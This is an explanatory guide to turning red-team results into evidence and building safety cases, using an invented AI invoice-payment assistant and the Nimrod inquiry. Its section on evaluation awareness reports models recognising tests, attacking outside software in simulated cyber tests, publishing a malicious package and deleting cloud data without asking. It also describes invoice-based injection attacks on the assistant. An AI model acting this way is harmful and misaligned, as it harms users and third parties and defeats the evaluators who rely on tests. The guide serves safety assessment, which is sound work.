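| Conclusion | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system with this rate would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the unacceptable rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
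| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The more harmful it would be to launch an unsafe assistant than to delay a safe one, the further the odds that the assistant is unsafe need to fall before launch. If it would be 100 times as harmful and the director starts from even odds, the odds need to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean tests if the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. A company could run 915 tests but probably not 92,097.

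Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. If the unacceptable failure rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000, 100,000 independent tests without a failure cannot halve the odds that the system has that rate. Rescoring the same results or summarising them differently cannot raise the ceiling. For failures this rare, a business needs other evidence, such as an inspection of the bank interface's rules.

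Clean results are much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur thinks critics who call safety benchmarks nearly worthless have overcorrected. A clean run of 520 tests is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, because a system with that rate would be expected to fail about five times. She calculates that the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a run with exactly one failure.

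One failure in 520 tests is also evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, since it is closer to the two or three failures expected at 0.5% than to the five expected at 1%. A clean run doesn't cancel out a theft that the testers have demonstrated, and under the invented company's pass mark, one theft is a failure whatever happened in the other tests.

The arithmetic is old, as Kaur says, and the failure rates in her tables are assumed rather than measured. Neither point changes the broad conclusion that a few hundred tests can give useful evidence about failures that happen one time in 100, but very little about failures that happen one time in 10,000.

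### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

The specialists in the company's plan will adapt each attack to the system's last response, so their attempts are not independent. If an expert sends 100 such probes, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different tester, or a new random seed for an automated attacker, and carries nothing over from the first.

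If the company counts 100 probes as 100 trials, a clean campaign appears to limit the success rate to 3%. If it counts the whole campaign as one trial, the formula shows only that a similar campaign has at most a 95% chance of succeeding, which is barely a limit. Kaur considers counting each probe as a trial the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse her framework to its own advantage.

A single clean campaign can still be good evidence if the testers nearly always break unsafe systems and rarely break acceptable ones. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign doesn't break the system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean tests to lower the odds as much when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%.

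If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns of this kind are weaker evidence than one of the better kind. If it would succeed against 90% of both, a clean campaign provides no evidence, even though a firm could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate. The two rates can be this close when the attack goal is too easy. Testers can make almost any assistant misread a smudged invoice, so if they fail to do so once, that is little evidence of whether the assistant would pay a thief.

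To measure how well a campaign tells safe systems from unsafe ones, the company needs to try it on both. It can reuse its deliberately weakened copy of the assistant as the unsafe system. An acceptable system is harder to find, because the company would already have to know that it was acceptable. For the rate at which the campaign wrongly flags acceptable systems, Kaur suggests using a cautious upper limit, which makes the evidence look weaker.

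### What to report with the result

Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one measure of harm reported with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the documents described how closely related the tests were.

Exact counts can also mislead if nobody says what was counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts (about 1.2%). But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give enough information to calculate what share of the 1,640 were harmful.

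She proposes a reporting template for clean results, with one copy for each kind of harm. The shortened example below is for the payments assistant, and all its entries are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and attacker | £900 reaches an account that is not on file. The attacker is a criminal using a real supplier's mailbox. |
| Method | A fixed set of emails, which the testers wrote before the run |
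| One trial | One email, sent to a freshly restored copy of the assistant |
| Trials and successes | 300 and 0 |
| Related trials | 30 invoices in ten versions each, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 |
| Upper bound at 95% | 1.0% if the trials were independent, or about 1.4% allowing for the groups |
| Judge | A check of the dummy bank's records, which caught all 50 thefts that the testers staged |
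| Known-unsafe comparison | The same 300 emails succeeded 84 times against a weakened copy |
| Supported conclusion | A success rate above 1.4% is unlikely for emails of this kind |
| Not covered | Other languages, invoices sent as photographs, and attackers who adapt |

### When the tests differ from real attacks

An upper bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If all 300 emails were in English, zero successes puts no upper bound on the success rate of emails in Polish, and testing another 3,000 English emails wouldn't change that. To apply the result to real use, the company needs a reason to believe that its test emails resemble the ones criminals will send.

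Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity of about 0.18 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real messages. The benchmarks clearly don't represent ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real attacks, because most of the messages came from people with no harmful purpose. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle that question.

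A deployer may be better placed than a researcher here, because the payments company's mail filter has probably blocked hundreds of fraudulent invoices and its clerks will remember others. Testers could start from those. They should also withhold some types of attack from the engineers, because an assistant can learn to resist particular wording without becoming harder to fool in general. OpenAI does something similar in its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts come from an attacking model it did not use to produce training data.

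OpenAI also tests models by replaying real work. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation unchanged, and had the new model produce the next turn with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 34 cases (0.063%) of serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. On the same tasks, it flagged 73 cases (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

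This makes a test more realistic, but the results don't apply to everyone. OpenAI treats them mainly as a signal about use inside the company, because outside users do different work. The payments company could replay its past emails through the assistant and learn about its own suppliers, but it would learn little about a fraud that nobody has tried on it yet.

### When a model recognises a test

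A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness". It can appear in the model's written reasoning or leave no visible trace.

Visible signs of evaluation awareness are now common in tests of some leading models. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found them in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Partly because of these signs, and partly because it had only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of awareness. Anthropic also found significantly more voiced awareness in Claude Sonnet 5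 than in earlier models.

A model's written reasoning probably doesn't reveal every time it recognises a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few explicit statements of awareness in its tests, and treats the count as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites signals consistent with recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

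Another approach is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones at rates well above chance. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model able to do this when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested while it was working.

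There is much less agreement on how far awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly helping with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Results on other tests changed little. Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation for the increases: considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, and the model might do the same in real use.

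*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* collects other results, which are mixed. In one study, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks is mildly reassuring too. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of those cases. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor.

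Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests that appeared to have internet access by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly identified a simulation, the attacks are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation when it published its malicious package, so a business can't dismiss such results.

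There is strong evidence that leading models often recognise tests, but mixed evidence that this greatly changes their results. It is reasonable to trust a clean result less when the model could easily have spotted the test. OpenAI takes this view of its own work. Astra made no attacks on planted targets in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked 55.4% of the time, but OpenAI warns that this result "does not establish" that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere.

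More tests of the same kind don't help, because the model can recognise the three-thousandth as easily as the first, but disguising the tests better might. OpenAI checked its replayed tasks by showing a model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asking it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. The payments company could run the same check on pairs of real and invented invoices. If a model can easily sort them, perhaps because every invented invoice is for a round £900, the testers should rewrite the invented ones before running any more tests.

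A bank interface that rejects unknown accounts avoids the problem, because it has no way of recognising a test.

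## Building a safety case

In tests of the invented payments assistant, none of the 300 attack emails succeeded, and the bank interface can reject unknown accounts. The company has to explain in its safety case which of these facts the launch decision depends on, and why. The writers should start with how the assistant will be used and what harm it could cause, then turn to the evidence. If they start with existing tests, they may overlook harms that nobody tested for.

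Much of the work on safety cases for general-purpose AI builds on two papers from 2024. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) describes how a developer could argue that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, October 2024) names four components of a safety case: an argument, evidence, a safety objective and a stated scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so a developer can't meet it just by following a standard or running the best available tests. Feakins and colleagues trace the influence of both papers on the International AI Safety Report and on templates from the UK AI Security Institute. A deployer can use the same structure and be much more specific, because it knows where its system will run and what could go wrong there.

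### The use, the hazards and the acceptable loss

The first step is to define the use and its limits. The hypothetical company decides that the assistant may pay an invoice without a clerk if the invoice is under £1,000, comes from a supplier already on file and consists of English text. All other invoices go to a clerk. The red team didn't test photographed invoices or invoices in other languages, but because these go to a clerk, the safety case doesn't have to show that the assistant can pay them safely.

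Lee and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, call this a constrained claim, because it holds only within stated limits. Some constrained claims also state that the system will stop or hand over to a person when it leaves those limits. The company would have to test that too, since an English invoice could contain hidden text in Polish.

The second step is to list the hazards. Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025), in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, first mapped how work moved through a hospital, then used a method called SHARD. In SHARD, analysts take each flow of information and consider what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. Here are the results for one flow in the payments example, the payment instruction that the assistant sends to the bank.

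| SHARD prompt | Invented hazard |
|---|---|
| Omission | An honest supplier receives nothing |
| Commission | The company pays a fraudster, or pays the same invoice twice |
| Early | The company pays before the goods arrive |
| Late | The company misses the due date and owes interest |
| Incorrect | The right supplier receives the wrong amount |

A red team looking for thefts would probably have found only half of the second row. The company should repeat the exercise for other flows, such as contract prices that could leave the company in a payment reference.

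Each hazard then needs a limit, and a named person who accepts the risk below it. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that detects wildfires, where one hazard was that the emergency services would miss a fire. The engineers therefore required the system to identify 95% of the active fires it imaged and to raise the alarm within three hours of a fire starting. For false alarms, the limit was the existing alert service's average of 52 a month. Vague limits are a common weakness. In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that authors often called a system no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was.

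In the invented company, the finance director accepts a loss of up to £5,000 a year from fraud through automatic payments. Duplicate payments, late payments and leaked prices each get a separate limit.

### Why the test result can't carry the case

Suppose four fraudulent invoices a month, or 48 a year, get past the mail filter. The 300 tests, in which no attack succeeded, indicate that no more than about 1% of such emails would succeed. Each theft takes just under £1,000.

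```
expected loss = attack emails × success rate × loss per theft

48 emails:       48 × 0.01 × £1,000 = £480
3,000 emails: 3,000 × 0.01 × £1,000 = £30,000
```

An average loss of £480 is well within the director's £5,000 limit. At a 1% success rate there is a 38% chance of at least one theft in the year, but most companies could tolerate that. However, the attacker chooses how many emails to send. The expected loss reaches the limit at 500 emails and six times the limit at 3,000, which software could write and send cheaply.

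More testing wouldn't solve this. The company would need about 1,800 independent clean tests to show that 3,000 emails would cost it no more than £5,000 on average, and 3,600 if the attacker sent 6,000.

The case therefore has to rest on controls that work however many emails arrive. The company chooses two and puts both in the bank interface, outside the model's reach:

- An approved-payee list. The interface rejects any automatic payment to an account that isn't on the list. Only finance staff can change the list, after phoning the supplier on a number they already hold.
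- A payment cap. No account can receive more than £2,000 in automatic payments in any 30 days. Anything above that goes to a clerk.

The list stops theft by strangers. The cap matters if a criminal's account gets onto the list anyway, perhaps because a forged letter fooled the finance staff. The criminal could then send 3,000 invoices and still take no more than £2,000 in 30 days without a clerk seeing a payment.

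### Choosing a kind of argument

Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures prevent it from doing so, the AI is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. Deployers can use the first two but can rarely support the third, because they can't inspect a supplier's training. The fourth was meant for much more powerful systems.

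The taxonomy from Lee and colleagues is broader and suits businesses better. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types that can overlap. Four kinds of argument cover most of what a deployer needs.

| Argument | Names in the CSIRO taxonomy | When it suits a business | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system can't do the harm | Control or intrinsic argument | The application doesn't need the power to do it | The assistant has no permission to edit supplier records |
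| Safeguards stop the harm | Barrier or layered argument | The application needs the power, and people can add independent checks | The list and the cap limit payments |
| It is no worse than what it replaces | Comparative argument | Nobody can name an ideal failure rate, but good records of the old process exist | The assistant makes fewer duplicate payments than clerks did |
| Its measured risk is under a threshold | Threshold-based argument | Failures are frequent enough to count, and no attacker controls them | The assistant misreads fewer than one amount in 1,000 |

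The first kind of argument is the strongest when it is available. If a system has no connection to the outside world, it can't send data out, and an engineer can check directly that there is no connection. The argument fails if there is a route that nobody noticed. OpenAI's test agents, for example, had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a shared service. An argument that the model would refuse to do the harm is much weaker for a deployer, because only tests can support it.

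Safeguards need to fail independently of each other. In the red team's finding, the assistant's summary of an invoice left out the change of bank details, so a clerk who sees only the summary is a poor check on the assistant. The clerk should see the invoice and the stored account number instead.

Comparisons with staff can also mislead because clerks make mistakes one at a time, while a fault in the assistant could affect every invoice from one supplier on the same night. Even at the same error rate, the assistant's worst day could be much worse than the clerks', so the comparison should include the largest single loss as well as the average.

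Lee and colleagues illustrate a threshold with a system that has an estimated risk score of 0.18 against an organisation's limit of 0.25. This comparison means little unless someone can say what a score of 0.25 would cost. The director's £5,000 is a better threshold because everyone knows what it means.

The taxonomy also includes arguments from compliance, whose premises are that a system follows a framework and that no system following it poses unacceptable risks. The second premise is far too strong for any current AI framework. Compliance can't be the objective of a safety case by the standard of Buhl and colleagues, though it can support a smaller claim, such as that the company keeps proper records.

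### Dividing the top claim

The company's top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe to pay English-text invoices under £1,000, from suppliers on file, without a clerk. The company then makes one smaller claim for each hazard, so that a reader can quickly spot any hazard without a claim.

A deployer also needs to know where the supplier's evidence fits. *The BIG Argument* by Habli and colleagues, whose initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded, joins four arguments that people often write separately:

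- The ethical argument covers who benefits, who bears the risk and what trade-offs the company has made.
- The system argument covers hazards and controls in the whole application, both inside its intended use and when something takes it outside.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers the data, training and testing of a model built for one task.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers the dangerous capabilities of a model such as an LLM. Habli and colleagues place the four arguments from Clymer and colleagues here.

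One example shows why the links between these levels matter. A model for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, learned to recommend sudden large changes in the dose of a blood-pressure drug, which can harm patients. It did so in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the developers identified this hazard, they changed what the training penalised, and the share fell to 8%. An overall accuracy score might not have revealed the problem.

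In the payments case, the safety case relies mainly on the system argument. The ethical argument could be short, but it should still address who bears the risks and who benefits. If the company saves on clerks while small suppliers wait longer for payment on held invoices, those suppliers bear a risk and get nothing for it. Habli and colleagues would have the company end such an arrangement.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) makes a related distinction between a supplier's top claim, which concerns the properties of a component, and an operating company's, which concerns an acceptable level of safety in actual use. Assumptions link the two cases. The payments company's supplier might claim that its model resists hidden instructions, on the assumption that a filter marks all outside text as untrusted. Only the company can show that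 this assumption is true.

### One argument in two notations

The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Both are usually drawn as diagrams, but indented text works just as well for a small case. CAE is named after the three parts of every safety case. In CAE, an argument is a rule for getting from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024), an early template for AI, uses CAE to argue that a model cannot help cyberattackers much.

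Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expanded part of that template to show the value of a side-claim, which states why the smaller claims are enough to support the main one. In their example, a developer claims that it could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. The total is seven days only if each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Stating that condition as a side-claim gives reviewers a specific assumption to question.

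Here is the invented company's argument about fraud in CAE:

```
CLAIM 1: Fraud through automatic payments costs at most £5,000 a year.

The argument splits the loss into where money can go, how much can go there, and how often this happens. Its side-claim is that if claims 2, 3 and 4 are true, the loss is at most £4,000 (2 accounts × £2,000).

Claim 2 is that automatic payments reach only accounts on a list that the assistant cannot change. The evidence is an inspection of the bank interface and permissions, a red-team test that replaced the assistant with a stand-in that obeys the testers, and a test with 300 attack emails, none of which led to a payment to an account off the list.

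  CLAIM 3: No account receives more than £2,000 automatically in
           any 30 days.
    EVIDENCE: Inspection of the rule, and tests around the limit.

  CLAIM 4: At most two listed accounts a year take fraudulent
           payments, and staff stop each within 30 days.
    EVIDENCE: Five years of fraud records.
    EVIDENCE: A trial of the monthly check of supplier statements.
```

The same argument in GSN looks like this:

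Goal 1 of the safety case is that fraud through automatic payments costs at most £5,000 a year. It applies to English-text invoices under £1,000 from suppliers on file. The strategy is to argue over where money can go, how much can go there, and how often this happens. The justification is that two accounts at £2,000 each come to £4,000, which is within the limit.

Goal 2 of the safety case is that automatic payments reach only accounts on a list that the assistant cannot change. The supporting evidence is an inspection of the interface and permissions, the stand-in test report, and the report on 300 attack emails.

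  GOAL 3: No account receives more than £2,000 automatically in
          any 30 days.
    SOLUTION: Rule inspection and limit tests.

  GOAL 4: At most two listed accounts a year take fraudulent
          payments, and staff stop each within 30 days.
    SOLUTION: Fraud records.
    SOLUTION: Report on the statement-check trial.
```

GSN calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions". It has a separate symbol for context, which makes the limits on the system's use hard to miss, and a diamond to mark undeveloped parts of the argument. CAE with side-claims puts more emphasis on why each step follows. Using one notation consistently matters much more than which one it is, and a company that has used neither should pick the one its reviewers already read.

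In both versions, red-teaming supports claim 2, but the claim doesn't depend on it. Even without the report on the 300 emails, the inspection and the stand-in test would still show that the assistant can't pay an unlisted account. The emails are useful because they show that the model rarely tries to. For the hazard of leaked prices, the safety case would have to rely more on red-team results, because no simple rule covers every sentence the assistant might write.

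### Defeaters, assumptions and what remains

The company next records the reasons to doubt its argument. Barrett and colleagues describe three types of these reasons, or defeaters, and the payments case has one of each. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if sound, does not support the claim.

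| Invented defeater | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The red team got the assistant to save a new account number for a supplier, so it can change the list | Rebuts claim 2 | The company moved the list into the bank interface, removed the permission and repeated the attack, which failed. Closed. |
| The stand-in test used a dummy bank, and the real interface may apply different rules | Undercuts the evidence for claim 2 | Staff tried to send 1p to an unlisted account that the company owns, and the real interface refused. Closed. |
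| The fraud records include only frauds that somebody noticed | Undermines the evidence for claim 4 | An auditor checked a sample of old payments and found no more, but the sample was small. Open, and passed to the finance director. |

The first row contains the red team's most valuable contribution. An approved-payee list that the assistant could edit would have looked fine in a diagram but would not have stopped anyone.

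When there are many defeaters, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that are likely to be right and easy to investigate. Working in that order reveals a fatal problem sooner. They also suggest imagining that the case has failed and asking why it most likely did.

The same record should list the assumptions and name someone responsible for each. The payments case assumes that staff phone suppliers before changing an account, and that someone does the monthly check every month. The company should treat an assumption as a defeater if nobody would notice when it stopped being true.

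The last step is to state the residual risk. If all the claims hold, fraud could still cost £4,000 a year. A third bad account would bring that to £6,000, over the limit, so the company agrees to suspend automatic payments after the second. Suspending payments wouldn't help if three bad accounts were active at once. The argument also doesn't cover attacks that trick the assistant into overpaying honest suppliers. The company could probably recover that money, but the hazard needs its own claim. The finance director signs a statement that lists these risks, including the open defeater.

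### How confident to be

A claim about a limited loss doesn't establish how sure the company is that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast, where "sunny all day" is the claim and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times in 20 is a reason for 95% confidence in it.

Different kinds of evidence raise confidence more than repetition does. A second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given only the first piece, but expected if the claim is true. Suppose the finance director is 70% sure of claim 2 after the 300 clean emails. Another 300 emails from the same testers would probably come back clean even if the claim were false. If the chance of a second clean run is 99% when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, that result raises the director's confidence only to 72%. The interface might pass an engineer's inspection 98% of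 the time if the claim is true but only 10% if it is false. A pass would then raise the director's confidence to 96%. These figures are invented, but they show why the inspection raises confidence more than a larger red-team exercise would.

Assurance 2.0 is the most developed method for judging the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) introduced it in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, after seeing existing safety cases struggle with machine-learning systems. As Barrett and colleagues apply it, the method has three stages. The writers first build a positive case in which every step follows logically once the evidence is accepted as strong enough. They and others then search for defeaters, which are objections to claims in the case. Finally, someone judges whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. Until the team has answered or formally accepted a defeater, the claim it challenges and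 every claim above it count as unsupported, so strong evidence elsewhere in the case can't offset a serious objection.

The method can also produce a number. If the parts of an argument are independent and all of them have to hold, confidence in the whole is their product:

```
confidence in the whole = p1 × p2 × ... × pn
```

A more cautious version adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the sum from 100%. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on their seven-day example, which has seven parts. Each of its three claims contributes two, the strength of the evidence and whether that evidence applies to real conditions, and the seventh is the side-claim that joins the three. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part. With lower, made-up confidence values, multiplying the parts gave 20% and the cautious version gave zero.

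The payments argument, which covers only one hazard, has the same structure. If the company were 95% sure of each of the argument's seven parts, multiplying those figures would give 70% confidence in the whole, and the cautious version would give 65%.

There are good objections to taking such numbers literally. The parts are rarely independent, since the same tired finance team changes the list, phones the suppliers and checks the statements. A more thorough case has more parts, so its score falls even if each addition makes the reasoning clearer. The starting values are mostly opinion. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the values, which would make the estimates repeatable but not necessarily right. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby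 themselves attach little meaning to the absolute values, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that no single measurement can capture confidence.

The numbers are still useful for comparing claims. If the company is 99% sure of claims 2 and 3 but only 80% sure of claim 4, it should spend its next week on the fraud records rather than on the model. The finance director would learn more from hearing that claim 4 is the weakest than from a figure of 78% for the whole case.

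### A published case: AI in prostate diagnosis

Few deployers have published a safety case for an AI product they bought, but Jia and colleagues published one for the Paige Prostate Suite. The software analyses digital images of prostate biopsies, marks tissue that may be cancerous and grades it. The case draws on one of three National Health Service sites in England that were trying out the software. Regulators had already approved it for sale in Britain, and partly in the United States, so the case concerned what could go wrong in the hospital.

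In the hospital's workflow, the software reads each slide, but its result stays hidden until the pathologist clicks a button. The pathologist then makes the final diagnosis. A team of clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers applied SHARD to this workflow and found eight hazards. They rated each by how likely the software was to make the error and how much harm could follow.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
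|---|---|---|---|
| Misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Reports cancer on a healthy slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Finds cancer but points to a healthy spot | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Map leaves out some of the cancer | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Map includes healthy tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Map marks only healthy tissue | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
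| Result arrives late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

The team rated a late result as negligible because pathologists can report without the AI, though a software engineer might have rated it as serious. They rated a missed cancer as significant because a patient could miss timely treatment, even though several slides from one patient usually give more than one chance to find the cancer.

The most useful finding for other deployers was that the hospital's own set-up created a risk of attaching a result to the wrong patient. To protect privacy, the hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to the software. Its IT staff responded to the risk by generating a unique link for each patient. The supplier could not have tested for this risk, because removing identities was a step that existed only at that site.

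The team wrote the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The top goal is that "sufficient controls are in place" for the risks of deployment. Four goals below it cover missed cancers, false alarms, partly incorrect output and late output, and each divides further by cause. The controls include the supplier's testing, training for pathologists, instructions stating that the pathologist decides, and extra laboratory tests.

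This is an excellent model of hazard analysis, but it falls short as a finished safety case. All the lowest goals carry the diamond for undeveloped parts because the hospital's safety teams and the wider evaluation had yet to provide the evidence. The top goal also concerns controls rather than patient outcomes. Several branches depend on pathologists correcting the software, but the team had not studied whether pathologists would come to trust it too much. In an earlier study without the map, one pathologist changed a correct cancer diagnosis to benign after the software pointed to a healthy spot. The team rated that hazard as negligible now that the map exists, but said it would need a new rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the tissue. Two of the seven co-authors had worked for Paige, and one still did.

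Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, followed 1,613 cases at the three sites, 1,049 of them with AI assistance. The hospitals introduced the software in phases. In one phase, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and then changed the diagnosis or grade in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%). Five of the changes could have affected treatment. In the last phase, pathologists could look at the AI's result at any time, and the mix of diagnoses did not differ significantly from the mix before the rollout.

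That is decent evidence that the software helps when a pathologist has already formed an opinion. It is weaker evidence about whether pathologists trust it too much, because in the last phase nobody recorded what the pathologist would have decided alone, and a stable mix of diagnoses could hide errors in both directions. Paige staff co-authored this study too.

The payments company could copy the phases at little expense. For the first month, clerks would decide on each invoice before seeing the assistant's draft, and the company would record how often the two disagreed and which was right. It would have its own evidence on misread amounts and duplicate payments before the assistant sent any money on its own.

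## How safety cases fail and how to review one

Safety cases fail mainly because their writers argue towards a conclusion they have already reached. One that failed this way contributed to 14 deaths. The writers usually want the system to run. In the invented payments company, the finance team and the engineers have spent months on the assistant, and managers have already announced a launch date. Even with a sound method, the writers could list only the hazards they know how to handle, trust the evidence that suits them and answer only the easy objections.

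### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing everyone on board. Leaking fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Eighteen months earlier, the defence company BAE Systems had finished a safety case that declared the aircraft safe.

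Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He called the safety case, which had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books).

The Ministry of Defence outsourced all the work on the Nimrod safety case, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped produce it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

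Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* traces the failure of the Nimrod safety case to an assumption that the aircraft was already safe, which turned the analysis into paperwork. The assumption had some basis, since Nimrods had been in service since 1969. But fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s too, and people had come to accept leaks as normal. Decades without this fire showed that it was rare, but not that fuel couldn't reach a pipe at 400 degrees, and by 2006 the aircraft were older and in heavier use. A supplier that points to 200,000 invoices processed without a theft is reasoning the same way, unless it also knows how many people tried to steal.

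Haddon-Cave listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases. One was the "self-fulfilling" case, whose writers argue that a system is safe when they should ask what could make it unsafe. Several others make that fault harder to notice. Consultants padded documents to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He had also seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and warned that complexity offers false comfort.

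At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, a former railway inspector complained of similar problems on the railways, where auditors tended to chase paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor at the payments company could make the same mistake by confirming only that somebody signs off the check of supplier statements every month. To find out whether the check works, the auditor would have to add a false account to a test copy of the approved-payee list and see whether the staff notice it.

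### Leveson's critique and the replies to it

The engineer Nancy Leveson centered a 2011 critique of safety cases on this failure. She argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. Designers are already trying to build a safe system and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so a safety analyst adds most by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

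The payments company's safety case has a weak point of this kind. Fraud stays within the finance director's limit only if no more than two fraudulent accounts a year get onto the approved list. If the writers checked the fraud records only after working out that the limit allowed two, they would probably find support for that number. A reviewer should count the frauds in those records before reading the writers' interpretation of them.

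Haddon-Cave himself told the nuclear engineers that safety cases are "invaluable" when people use them properly. His review had recommended that the ministry keep them, provided that it wrote shorter ones in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would probably have achieved little on its own. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, had a more practical version of the idea, which was for writers to argue that the risks are under control and state where those risks still need work.

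Modern methods such as Assurance 2.0 formally record doubts about a safety case as "defeaters". This helps, but the people writing the case usually choose the defeaters, and a team in a hurry can list only objections it knows how to answer. Kelly, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation, warned that building a safety case and challenging one take different skills, and that the second is too often missing. Somebody outside the project should therefore write at least some of the defeaters.

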